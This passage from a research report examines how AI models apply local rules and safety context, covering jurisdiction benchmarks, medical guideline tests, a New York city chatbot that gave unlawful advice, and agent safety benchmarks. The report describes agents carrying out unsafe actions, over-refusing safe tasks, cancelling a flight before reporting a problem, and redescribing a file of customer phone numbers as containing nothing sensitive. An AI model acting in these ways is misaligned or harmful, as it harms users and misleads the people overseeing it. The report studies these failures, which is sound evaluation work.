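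Newer models have done better. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, found that one pre-release model scored higher on the test than any other it had tried. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts a model called Beam among the highest scorers on the text-only part. That part contains 107 of the test's 279 questions, and the other 172 require images. Judging samples by eye is a large part of bench work, so the text-only score doesn't cover some of the knowledge that would be hardest to learn from writing.

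These scores suggest that models can learn at least some practical laboratory knowledge from text. They may have found it scattered through forums and the methods sections of papers, or inferred it from general biology. But a written test with an answer key can cover only knowledge that somebody has put into words. A high score therefore shows that a model has learned things people seldom write down, but it is weak evidence that the model has learned things people can't put into words.

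Trials with novices come closer to testing the difference. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to carry out a series of laboratory tasks themselves, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The core series was completed by 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not significant. The group with models succeeded more often on four of five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

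*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology questions and problems done entirely on a computer. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those without.

The contrast fits the view that some laboratory skill has to be practised, but there are other explanations. A novice may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or may describe it so badly that even an excellent adviser couldn't help. So few people finished the series in either group that the trial could have missed a fairly large benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so it doesn't show how a novice would do with current models.

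### A limit that more training cannot remove

The support assistant learned from one firm's chats and was used at the same firm. The virology test covers methods that work much the same way in any laboratory. Neither shows what happens when the right answer to a question differs from one place to another.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues give an example in a footnote. A customer writes that she can't track her employee's hours during business trips. If she has the premium version of the software, something is broken and the support worker has to find out what, but if she has the standard version, she needs to upgrade to get the feature. Her message is the same either way, so however much a model has learned about the software, it can't choose the right reply unless she has mentioned her version or someone asks.

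The general result takes only a few lines. Suppose hospitals A and B send a model exactly the same text, and the correct answer is *a* at one and *b* at the other. A model that always answers the same way is wrong at one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the model answers *a* with probability *q*, it can answer *b* with probability at most 1 − *q*, so its average accuracy over the two hospitals is at most

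½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½

With many hospitals, let *pᵢ* be the share of them where answer *i* is correct, and *qᵢ* the probability that the model gives answer *i*. If each hospital sends the request equally often, then

accuracy = Σ *pᵢqᵢ* ≤ the largest *pᵢ*

because the *qᵢ* add up to at most 1, and an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. The best a model can do is to give the commonest answer every time. Its accuracy then equals the share of hospitals that use that answer.

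If a model gave each answer as often as the guidelines do, its accuracy would be Σ *pᵢ*², where *pᵢ* is the share of guidelines that give answer *i*. This is the probability that two guidelines drawn at random agree, and it is lower than the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. For the gentamicin dose, always answering 5 milligrams would match 85% of the British guidelines that use the drug, but answering 5 and 7 in the guidelines' proportions would match only about 75% of the time.

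Training can change the *qᵢ* but not the *pᵢ*, which depend on the hospitals. Even a model that had memorised every hospital's protocol would face the same limit, because it still would not know which hospital's patient it was treating.

Suppose doctors all over Britain sent the same request as the one for bed 12, for a patient with sepsis of unknown origin, and nothing in it showed which hospital it came from. The most common treatment appears in only 18 of 78 guidelines, so a model could match the local guideline at most 23% of the time. This is a limit on following local rules and doesn't directly measure injuries. The same model could score 100% if an examiner marked it against a single national answer.

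The limit is less severe when one answer is acceptable in several places. Then *pᵢ* is the share of hospitals that would accept answer *i*, and these shares can add up to more than 1. The agent could order a kidney test before the first dose on either side of the border, since the neighbouring country doesn't forbid the test. It could also write out the time of the second dose instead of relying on "once daily", which would avoid the six o'clock problem here and do no harm in a hospital with better software. A model could learn both habits from public text that doesn't mention this ward. The dose is harder, because no single number satisfies both a 5-milligram and a 7-milligram protocol. "Follow your local protocol" would be a correct reply in both hospitals, but an agent placing the order has to enter a number.

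Real requests are rarely identical, of course. The chart may include the hospital's name, or the staff may use a local abbreviation. If *z* stands for whatever clue the request contains, the limit becomes

accuracy ≤ Σ P(*z*) × (the largest *pᵢ* among hospitals that send clue *z*)

An extra clue can raise this limit but never lower it. More training can help a model use clues, so in practice it may still improve accuracy a good deal. The clue also has to outweigh the model's usual answer. Collins and Thorne discuss "overshadowing", in which one answer dominates the written record so much that models keep giving it even when a small change in the question makes it wrong. A hospital's name at the top of a chart is such a change.

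Some clues also let the agent infer more than others. It might infer from the chart's language which country it was in, and therefore whether the ministry's rule applied. But it couldn't infer which dose to give, because two hospitals in the same country can use different ones. With the hospital's name, it could work out the dose too, but only if it had some way to learn that hospital's protocol.

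## Which country's rules does a model apply, and can it keep them apart?

The model behind the agent for bed 12 may well have learned the health ministry's published rule about the kidney test, but the agent can still go wrong if it assumes it is working in another country, or if the model learned the rule as belonging to the country next door.

A model's default jurisdiction is the country or legal system it assumes when the user names none. Binding means attaching each rule to the jurisdiction or institution it belongs to. Researchers have measured both, mostly with questions about law and public services, because the official answers differ by country and can be looked up.

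### What models assume when nobody names a country

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 prompts, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", that name no country, agency or statute. Four of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, came from American developers and three from Chinese ones. Several have had successors since. Each model received every prompt in both English and Mandarin Chinese under three conditions: with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message), with one telling it to be helpful and concise, and with one telling it to give a single best answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers and recorded which country's institutions each one relied on. A second reader relabelled 150 of them and agreed on 125.

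When the models had to give one answer, 74.5% of their answers to English prompts used an American framework, and 53.3% of their answers to Chinese prompts used a Chinese one. With no system prompt, only about 24% of the English answers used an American framework. Another 72% stayed general or compared several countries, which is sensible when a question doesn't indicate a country. Instructing the models to be helpful changed little. Requiring one answer made hardly any difference in Chinese, since about 51% of answers used a Chinese framework without that requirement.

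The language of the prompt mattered more than where the developer was based. When the models were prompted in English and forced to choose, the Chinese models picked an American framework 81% of the time and the American models did so 70% of the time. When the prompts were in Chinese, the American models picked a Chinese framework 59% of the time and the Chinese models did so 46% of the time.

When a question gives no clue about the country, a model does best to default to the most likely one. If Americans send more English questions about unemployment insurance than people from any other country, the United States is the best single guess, though it is still wrong for everyone else who asks in English. But a model's default probably depends on who wrote its training text, and those writers may differ a good deal from the people who ask it questions. Wang and Suresh suggest that English terms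 such as "income tax" appear mostly alongside American agencies and statutes, though their study can't establish what causes the default. They cite a report that Canadian accountants had to correct AI advice in the 2026 tax season because it applied American tax rules.

Bare noun phrases are an extreme test, because people usually write more and a chatbot can ask where they live. So these rates describe what models do without context, and they don't measure how often people receive the wrong country's law. For an agent, though, the pressure to give one answer is quite realistic, because the agent on the ward with bed 12 can't place an order that compares several countries' rules. The language of the chart may not help it either, since neighboring countries often share a language.

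*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 3,077 requests for information in English, drawn from questions that people had really asked chatbots. An answer failed the check for US bias if the question gave no hint of a country and the answer relied on American agencies, laws or dollar amounts without saying that they were American. One failing answer, to the question "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?", recommended the Internal Revenue Service and the county assessor's office.

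| Model | US bias without web search | US bias with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | about 4% | about 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 10% | about 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | about 14% | about 9% |

Web search reduced the bias only for Gemini. The rate roughly doubled for the other two models, although Ceron and colleagues tested only whether search lowered it, so they give no significance level for the increases. Perhaps an English search that names no country brings up mostly American pages.

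These rates are lower than the 24% that Wang and Suresh found, but they cover many real questions, such as one about foods high in protein, that have much the same answer everywhere. The failure rate is presumably higher among questions whose answers depend on the country. The measure is also rough, since two annotators who judged a sample of answers for US bias agreed only weakly, even after discussing their disagreements (a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement). The examples of bias include an answer about the easiest way to make money that suggested Craigslist and DoorDash, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that answer is biased.

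A wrong default can do harm within minutes if the user is in danger. The online magazine Scienceline describes a study in which Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues sent messages from an imaginary suicidal user to 29 chatbots. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for services in another country. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, most of the chatbots gave American numbers, and only just over half could give the right one after the researchers told them the location. A developer can fix the default by passing the user's location to the model, as some of the large chatbots seem to do, but that wouldn't have helped the apps that already had the location and still gave the wrong number.

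### A chatbot for one city

New York City's MyCity chatbot shouldn't have needed a default, because it was built to tell business owners about one city's rules. Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched it in the autumn of 2023, and two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it in 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) summarizes their findings. Business owners who followed the chatbot's answers would have broken the law, for example by taking a cut of their employees' tips. The chatbot also said that shops could refuse cash, suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

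Two of these errors look like a general American rule given in place of a local exception. No federal law requires a shop to take cash or a private landlord to accept a voucher, but New York City has rules on both. The error about tips can't have the same explanation, because federal law also forbids employers to keep them. The bot misstated the public laws of the one city it was built for. The newsrooms could test it only from outside, so we don't know how much of the error came from confusing one place with another and how much came from ordinary mistakes.

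The bot stayed online for almost two years after that. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes a city commissioner, Kevin Kim, as saying "That can't happen to government" about an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit. The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and limited the questions the bot would take. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", and by 4 February the city had taken it down. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) notes that Mamdani had cited the bot's cost, about $500,000, as an example of government waste.

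### When the question names the guideline

Radiologists have run a more controlled test. For *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) looked for situations in which an American professional society and a non-American one give conflicting advice about brain or spine imaging. The societies might disagree on whether to scan, which scan to use, or when or how to do it. These differences are often part of how a whole hospital works. For a suspected stroke, American protocols start with a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French ones favour early MRI, so the wrong choice of scan can disrupt the steps planned around it.

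The researchers wrote 30 imaginary cases of this kind and gave them to three models in the spring of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Mistral Large from France and DeepSeek R1 from China. When the question named no guideline, each model gave the American answer in 27 of the 30 cases. Asking in French made little difference, with 26 American answers from o3, 25 from DeepSeek and 24 from Mistral.

Wang and Suresh found a much stronger effect of language, but they compared English with Chinese and asked about public institutions. Chinese text about labour law is presumably mostly about Chinese labour law, whereas medical writing in many languages relies on American research. In a count cited by Bazerbachi and colleagues, American articles made up 31% of the citations in 77 lung cancer guidelines, and no other country's share reached 15%.

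The researchers then named a guideline in the question, asking about every case once with the American guideline and once with the other, and counted the correct answers.

| Model | US guideline named | Non-US guideline named | Non-US, with web search | Non-US, with guideline attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 23 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Mistral Large | 24 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
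| DeepSeek R1 | 26 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The models were right 77 to 87% of the time for American guidelines and 30 to 37% of the time for the others. A model that ignored which guideline was named would give the same answer both times. Since the two guidelines conflict, it could be right at most once per case, or 30 times out of 60. The tested models were right 33, 34 and 35 times, so telling them which guideline to follow had almost no net effect.

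Web search helped o3 most, Mistral somewhat less and DeepSeek least, and o3's gain was large. Attaching the guideline as a PDF brought all three to between 80 and 90% accuracy on the non-American guidelines. (According to the abstract, this restored every model's accuracy to above 90%, but in the results Mistral scored 87% and DeepSeek exactly 90% over all 60 questions.) The researchers tested both remedies through each company's public website but had put the earlier questions to the models directly, so some of the improvement, though probably not much, could come from that change.

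The models could apply a French or British guideline when given the PDF, so they probably failed without it because they hadn't learned its contents well enough. If a French guideline appears once in a model's training data and the American one appears hundreds of times, the model may present the American advice as French. That error comes partly from not knowing the French guideline and partly from linking the American advice to the wrong country, and this experiment can't separate the two causes.

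The researchers later tested MedGemma 1.5, a small Google model specialised in medicine. It was right in 15 of 30 cases for American guidelines and in one of 30 for the others. DeepSeek R1 is more than 150 times its size, so comparing the two gives only weak evidence about whether medical training helps or hurts. The results do suggest that a hospital shouldn't assume a model will apply the right country's guidelines because it is described as medical.

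### Three legal systems at once

To test binding separately, a researcher needs questions on rules that the models already know. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,149 questions for *CrossLex* on 55 legal issues that arise in China, California and Germany, using facts that could occur in any of the three. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract's validity may depend on whether a guardian ratifies it. In California, the teenager may be able to cancel it. German law may require the consent of a legal representative, before or after the purchase.

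The benchmark turns such a case into three tasks. In the single task, the question names one jurisdiction, say Germany, and the model picks the right conclusion from several options. In the combination task, every option lists a conclusion for all three jurisdictions, and the model picks the one where all three are correct. In the matching task, the model assigns one conclusion from a pool to each of China, California and Germany, and scores only if all three are correct.

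| Model | Single | Combination | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can know the rules of several legal systems and still fail to match each rule to the right system. The fall from the first column to the last is striking, but it needs some care to interpret.

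Scores are lower on the combination task partly because three answers have to be right instead of one. If Claude Opus 4.8 is right 98.3% of the time for each jurisdiction and its errors are independent, it should get all three right 0.983³ ≈ 95% of the time. Its actual score was 86.9%, so matching was somewhat harder than answering three separate questions. The combination task is easier than it looks, because a model that is sure about Germany can discard every option that has Germany wrong.

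The low scores of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are harder to accept as a measure of legal confusion. CrossLex also gives scores for each jurisdiction within the matching task, and GPT-5.6 averaged 48.3% on these. If they cover the same questions as the overall score, then on the questions where it didn't get everything right, the share of individual matches it got right was

(48.3 − 43.7) / (100 − 43.7) ≈ 8%

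That is an average of about 0.25 matches out of three. Assigning the three correct conclusions at random would give an average of one match. Llama 3.3, a much weaker model from 2024, averaged about 1.4 matches on the questions it failed. GPT-5.6 and Gemini mostly got all three right or all three wrong.

The way Yang and colleagues chose their questions is another reason for doubt. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 had independently agreed on the answer. The successors of two of those models then failed more than half the matching questions, and it would be odd if they did so because they confused German law with Californian. More likely, something in the task's format or the scoring made them fail whole questions at a time. The filter may also have raised the scores on the other two tasks, because it removed questions on which strong models disagreed.

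Llama is better evidence of a binding problem. By the same arithmetic as for Claude, it should have matched all three jurisdictions about 89% of the time, but it did so only 27.6% of the time. It still placed about 62% of the individual conclusions correctly, which suggests that it had learned most of the rules but mixed up some of the labels, though it may also have chosen false conclusions from the pool. Claude's errors were also partial, but it made far fewer. Binding was therefore a serious weakness in an older open model and a modest one in the best model Yang and colleagues tested. Every developer in the table except Meta, which makes Llama, has since released stronger models, but nobody seems to have run the matching task on them.

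The models often cited the wrong law even when their conclusion was right. On the single task, the four closed models tested scored between 46 and 61% for their citations, on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing ones. A user who checked the cited statute might therefore find that it didn't support the answer, even though the answer was correct.

Yang and colleagues also tried retrieval, using software that identified the jurisdiction in a question, searched only that jurisdiction's law by keyword and gave the results to the model. In some settings the model then chose the right answer more often, but retrieval did little to raise a score that required both the right answer and the right citations. The radiologists got much larger gains from documents, but they attached the one guideline that held the answer, whereas a keyword search may return the wrong passage. Additional training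 on CrossLex questions helped small models cite the right law considerably more often.

### Wrong state or wrong year?

When a model gives the wrong number for one place, the number is sometimes correct for another. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, checked how often this happens with Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each state sets its own income limits. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three exactly defined limits in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, asking each of the 153 questions twice. The models had no web search and did little or no reasoning before they answered.

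The models were right in 48 to 68% of their answers about pregnant women and infants, but in only 21 to 28% of those about parents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current figure both times on 25 of the 153 questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 10. For infants in New Mexico, for example, GPT gave 405% of the federal poverty level, which is New York's limit.

These counts depend heavily on which other explanations the examiner checks for. For parents in Oklahoma, Claude answered 41%. That is Iowa's current figure, but it was also Oklahoma's in 2018, so Claude may have given an outdated figure for the right state. If Feng had counted every wrong answer that equalled some other state's figure, the totals would have been 47 for GPT and 37 for Claude. Under the strictest check they fall to 15 and 8.

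Even some of those could be coincidence, because each limit has only 30 to 36 different values across the 51 places, so a wrong guess has a fair chance of being right somewhere. Feng also looked for leakage, where the model gives the correct figure for one state and repeats it as the answer for another. There was no significant sign of it, but the test was too small to rule it out.

A hospital can correct a binding error by telling the agent where it is being used and giving it the local rule, but it can correct an outdated figure only by supplying a current document. British hospitals revise their antibiotic guidelines so often that an agent could easily have the right hospital's protocol and still give last year's dose.

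Trained lawyers also pick the wrong state's law, so a model shouldn't be held to a standard of perfection that no court meets. In an experiment reported in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), judges had to decide which American state's law governed an accident claim. In one version, a South Dakota court should have applied Nebraska law because both parties lived in Nebraska. Nine judges chose Kansas, where the accident had happened, and five of them argued that the parties didn't share a home state. OpenAI's GPT-4o made no error in that version. In another, two judges seem to have avoided Kansas law on purpose because it capped the damages. GPT-4o made errors elsewhere, mostly where the law set a loose standard instead of a firm rule, so the experiment doesn't show that models are better than judges at such questions in general.

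### High marks in Kenya

Models did very well in the largest test of how they handle Kenyan clinical cases, though they ought to do badly if they lean towards American rules. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used 507 cases that Kenyan nurses had written from their own experience. Five models and a group of 51 Kenyan doctors answered them. Six Kenyan family physicians, each with at least ten years' experience, then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

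The models scored higher than the doctors on most of the 11 criteria. For agreement with medical guidelines, the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72, and the doctors averaged 2.86. o3 also averaged higher than the doctors, 4.86 to 4.33, for attention to cultural and regional factors and to the resources a clinic has, although one would expect local doctors to score higher there.

The comparison favours the models in several ways. More than half of the doctors had been in practice for less than a year. They wrote a median of 100 words per case, as if advising a competent nurse, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015 words, which left more room for remarks about what a rural clinic can do. The raters could probably guess which answers came from doctors and which from models, and they often disagreed with each other. Mwaniki and colleagues add that a short answer from a doctor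 may reflect a sensible judgement about what the patient can afford. The result still can't be dismissed, because experienced Kenyan physicians read hundreds of answers from each model and rarely found them unsuited to the local setting.

The neuroradiology study also tested o3 and DeepSeek R1, and there they followed non-American guidelines only about a third of the time. The models hadn't changed much between April and August 2025, so most of the difference between the two studies' results must come from the tests.

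One difference is that the prompt in the Kenyan test told each model that it was a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and should use local guidelines where appropriate, so the models didn't have to assume a country. That can't be the whole explanation, because o3 still did badly on neuroradiology when the question named the guideline.

The choice of cases probably matters more. Bazerbachi and colleagues used only cases in which the American guideline and another one conflict. Kenyan nurses wrote about whatever they saw at work, and for much of that, such as a dehydrated child or a woman bleeding after birth, good advice is similar in most countries. Suppose that local rules differ from a model's habitual answer in a share *d* of cases. If the model is right with probability *a* when they agree and *b* when they differ, then

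accuracy = (1 − *d*) × *a* + *d* × *b*

In the neuroradiology study *d* was 1 for the non-American guidelines, and o3's accuracy there gives a *b* of about 37%. Take 95% as a plausible value for *a*. If local rules differ in one case out of 20, the same model scores

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 37% ≈ 92%

An examiner would call that excellent, even though the model still gets most of the conflicting cases wrong.

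The two studies also measured different things. The radiologists marked each answer against one guideline, while the Kenyan physicians gave a general rating for attention to local conditions. An answer can deserve a 5 for that if it suggests a drug the clinic is likely to stock and mentions when to refer the patient, even if it gives a dose that differs from the national protocol. Such an error should have lowered the rating for agreement with guidelines, but perhaps not by much in an answer of several hundred words that was otherwise sound.

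The CrossLex results fit the same explanation. Its single task names the jurisdiction, uses rules that strong models had already agreed on and offers a few written options, so models score close to 100%. The neuroradiology cases offered no options, and the models had probably seen little of the rarer guidelines. When Wang and Suresh withheld the country, even a model that knew every country's law could not have known which one the user needed. A developer could therefore advertise a model truthfully by citing the best of these results, even though the worst would give a critic grounds to condemn the same model.

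A hospital needs to know how large *d* is for the work it wants to hand over. For advice on rehydrating a child, it may be close to zero. For the first treatment of sepsis of unknown origin in Britain, it averages at least 77% across the hospitals that Soper and colleagues compared, whichever regimen a model habitually gives. A hospital that wants to know whether its agent will order the kidney test for bed 12 should try it on patients for whom the two countries' rules differ. The hospital could see an excellent average score over ordinary patients and learn almost nothing about that order.

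## Can agents tell when the setting makes an ordinary action dangerous?

An agent that refused every order would pass a test made up only of dangerous cases. Researchers therefore give the agent the same request in two settings, one where the action is safe and one where it is dangerous, and score it on both.

Suppose a tester writes 100 pairs of drug orders, each pair consisting of the same order on two wards, and tries three agents.

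| Agent | Dangerous orders it stops | Safe orders it carries out | Pairs with both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| Carries out everything | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 |
| Tells the wards apart fairly well | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 70 to 80 |

The agent that refuses everything looks best if you see only the first column. The third agent makes 30 mistakes, and each can spoil at most one pair, so it gets at least 70 pairs right. An agent that ignores the setting and guesses, acting with probability *q*, gets both halves of a pair right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 25%.

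Even a paired score can overstate how well an agent would do on a working ward, because half the test cases are dangerous and far fewer real orders are. If 10 orders in 1,000 are dangerous, the third agent will stop eight of them and block 99 of the 990 safe ones. Staff would see about twelve false alarms for every real one, and might well start overriding the alarms.

*Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this, paired requests with images to make 1,960 combinations, half of them safe. For example, a question about how to practise running might come with a picture of a clean walkway or of a cliff edge. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded suitably to 94.8% of chat questions when the image was safe and 43.5% when it wasn't. On instructions for a household robot, the figures were 98.4% and 13.4%. LLaVA 1.6, a small open model, scored 99.1%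 and 1.7% on the chat questions. Its average of 50.4% is about what a model would get by complying with every request. Having models reason explicitly about safety raised the average, but also led them to object to more of the safe requests. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) extends the approach to longer conversations, but its safe and unsafe versions differ in the user's intent rather than the setting.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with tools on 263 pairs of tasks and gives credit only when an agent gets both tasks in a pair right. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents cancelled a flight, found that they couldn't rebook it, and only then reported a problem. Danger is only one of the reasons to hold back in these tasks. Others include missing details and broken tools.

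### When there is no safe way to do what the user asked

*AURA-Eval*, released in September 2026, focuses on risks that arise in ordinary work, with no attacker involved. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) began with 157 records of agents using tools, cut each one off at the point where the risk appeared or just before the harmful step, and had a model write the next thought and action. They also used language models to rewrite the setting. In one example, a user wants a computer shut down at midnight, and the rewrite changes the computer from one running video-editing software to an intensive-care monitor.

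The rewriting changed one thing at a time: how bad the direct result would be, how many people or files it would affect, how vulnerable they were, what else depended on them, whether anyone could stop the action first, and whether anyone could undo it. The final set has 1,249 cases, including 408 matched pairs. Each pair has one case in which the agent has a safe way to do what the user asked, and one in which it has none and should stop, ask or suggest something else.

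The researchers tested 20 models: five they class as frontier models, ten general open models, and five open models with extra safety training. A panel of three language models judged whether each action was safe. Some of the results on the matched pairs follow.

| Model | Unsafe actions when no safe way exists | Unsafe actions when a safe way exists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.8% | 3.4% |
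| GPT-5.4 | 33.1% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.7% | 3.0% |
| RealSafe-R1 32B (safety-trained) | 39.7% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.3% | 5.9% |

Over all 1,249 cases, the frontier models acted unsafely 27 to 40% of the time when there was no safe way, and 5 to 7% when there was one. The general open models did so 58 to 83% and 12 to 22% of the time, respectively. The frontier models' lower rates didn't come from frequent refusals. When a safe way existed, flat refusals made up at most 3% of their safe responses, compared with about 10% for the two RealSafe models.

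So the better models respond to the setting, but they still carry out roughly a third of the requests they should have stopped. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

Not all the pairs meet the ideal design, because the researchers changed the request itself where changing the surroundings wasn't enough. In one pair, the user asks the agent to email a new cryptocurrency account's private key in one version and its public address in the other. An agent can get both right just by knowing that private keys are secret. The scoring can also miss excessive caution, because it counts only flat refusals as over-refusing. An agent that asked for confirmation before every step would probably look safe in both versions, although the separate breakdown of action types would show what it was doing.

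The judges can also make mistakes. An earlier panel of five models agreed with human reviewers on 79% of 84 sample actions. That sample deliberately included cases that split the judges, and the panel agreed with the reviewers 97% of the time when all five models voted the same way. Mistakes on this scale could shift any one figure in the table by several points, but they are very unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points or more for every model.

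Shang and colleagues took cases in which a model had acted safely and rewrote them so that nobody could check the action first. The model then acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases, the largest effect of any change they examined this way. Some of those cases would have turned out unsafe on a rerun without any changes, because the researchers had picked cases that went well the first time. But when they instead increased the number of people or files affected, the model acted unsafely in only 14 of 78 cases, so chance probably explains fewer than half of the 45.

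In one of these cases, a user wanted to send a marketing agency a list of customers' names, emails and phone numbers. Eight of nine models held back at first. When the user approved the sharing of "standard marketing contact info" in advance and said he would be unavailable, all nine sent it, and most switched to describing the same file as containing nothing sensitive. The user's approval arguably made sending the file more acceptable, but the phone numbers were no less personal than before.

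### From a single action to a whole plan

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, October 2026), from Toshiba's Cambridge laboratory, tests an agent that runs a household. It describes homes in text, as lists of objects with properties such as material, temperature and cleanliness. It defines 41 ways an action can become hazardous, and creates safe and unsafe versions of a scene by changing the relevant property. For example, wiping a burner with a cloth is fine if the burner is cold but risks a fire or a burn if it's hot.

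The first part of the test has the model classify 500 safe and 500 unsafe actions. The researchers chose the two sets separately for variety, so an action in one may have no counterpart in the other. They can therefore report only the accuracy on each set, not a paired score. The second part has 243 chores, such as boiling a potato, in homes with about twelve hazards each. The model writes a complete plan, and a simulator carries it out and records every hazard it triggers. A plan succeeds safely if it finishes the chore without triggering any.

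Four of the nine models were commercial and five were open. The last column below shows each model's best result with help: example plans that avoid hazards, written safety guidelines, a request to review the plan, or a combination of these.

| Model | Safe actions judged correctly | Unsafe actions judged correctly | Safe, successful plans without help | Safe, successful plans with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
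| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.3% | 99.2% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.6% | 96.4% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.0% | 97.4% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 78.4% | 16.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.4% | 91.8% | 15.6% | 31.3% |

Gemini caught nearly every unsafe action but also classified almost a quarter of the safe ones as unsafe, an error that a test on dangerous cases alone would not have shown. Qwen3-32B had the best overall accuracy, 92.6%, but only about 51% of its plans were free of hazards, even with help. Farag and colleagues conclude that the ability to recognise a hazard in a single action doesn't carry over to making long plans that are safe.

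Part of that fall is simple arithmetic. If a model catches each hazard 91.8% of the time and a home has twelve, it will catch all of them about 36% of the time:

0.918¹² ≈ 0.36

Without help, 28% of Qwen's plans were free of hazards, which isn't far below that. The same sum for Gemini gives 0.992¹² ≈ 91%, but only 37% of its unaided plans were free of hazards, so compounding can't be the main reason there. (The sums are rough, since a plan can avoid some hazards altogether, for example by using a different plate.)

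A more likely explanation for Gemini is that the first test included a safety reminder and a direct question about whether an action was safe, whereas the unaided planning test included only a chore. When Gemini was given examples, guidelines and a request to review its plan, 85% of its plans were free of hazards. It seems to have had most of the knowledge already but not used it. Some of the hazards are also minor, such as a cupboard left open at the end. Hazards left behind after the chore accounted for 62% of Gemini's unsafe runs.

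Help also had drawbacks. When GPT-5-mini reviewed its plans, the share without hazards rose from 61 to 70%, but it finished fewer chores, and the share of chores it completed safely fell from 53 to 48%. Judged on hazards alone, the small Qwen3-4B would seem about as good as GPT-4.1, since it avoided all hazards nearly as often, in 59% of its reviewed plans. But it completed only 22% of the chores.

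### Taboos that models know and still break

A green hat is a bad present for a man in China, where it implies that his wife is unfaithful, but a good one in Saudi Arabia. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories and wrote three kinds of question about them. The first asks directly whether an action is acceptable where the taboo applies. The second asks the same about a place where it doesn't apply. The third is a trap, an ordinary-sounding request that leads towards the taboo without mentioning it. For example, a user might ask for help choosing a card to go with a green hat for a Chinese colleague.

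The over-sensitivity rate is the share of harmless questions that a model gets wrong, usually because it flags a taboo where there is none. The safety violation rate is the share of traps that the model answers in an offensive or harmful way, as judged by GPT-4o. A model that approved of everything would have an over-sensitivity rate of zero and a very high violation rate.

Across twelve models and three languages, over-sensitivity rates ranged from 9 to 48% and violation rates from 63 to 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest over-sensitivity rate in every language, at 9 to 13%, but fell into 82 to 90% of the traps. In English, GPT-4o-mini answered 76% of the direct questions correctly but fell into 71% of the traps.

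He and colleagues then compared what each model knew about a taboo with what it did. In English, GPT-4o-mini knew but broke 68% of the taboos, and knew and respected only 27%. Together, these figures imply that it knew 95% of the taboos, which is hard to reconcile with its 76% score on the direct questions. There are several questions per taboo, so the study probably counts a taboo as known when the model gets only some of them right. The true gap between knowledge and behavior may therefore be smaller, but it is too wide for this to explain all of it.

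Models also tended to break fewer taboos in cultures distant from the language of the question. When asked in English, for example, GPT-4o-mini broke fewer the further a culture was from the English-speaking world (a correlation of −0.47). Models may take local customs into account only when a setting looks foreign.

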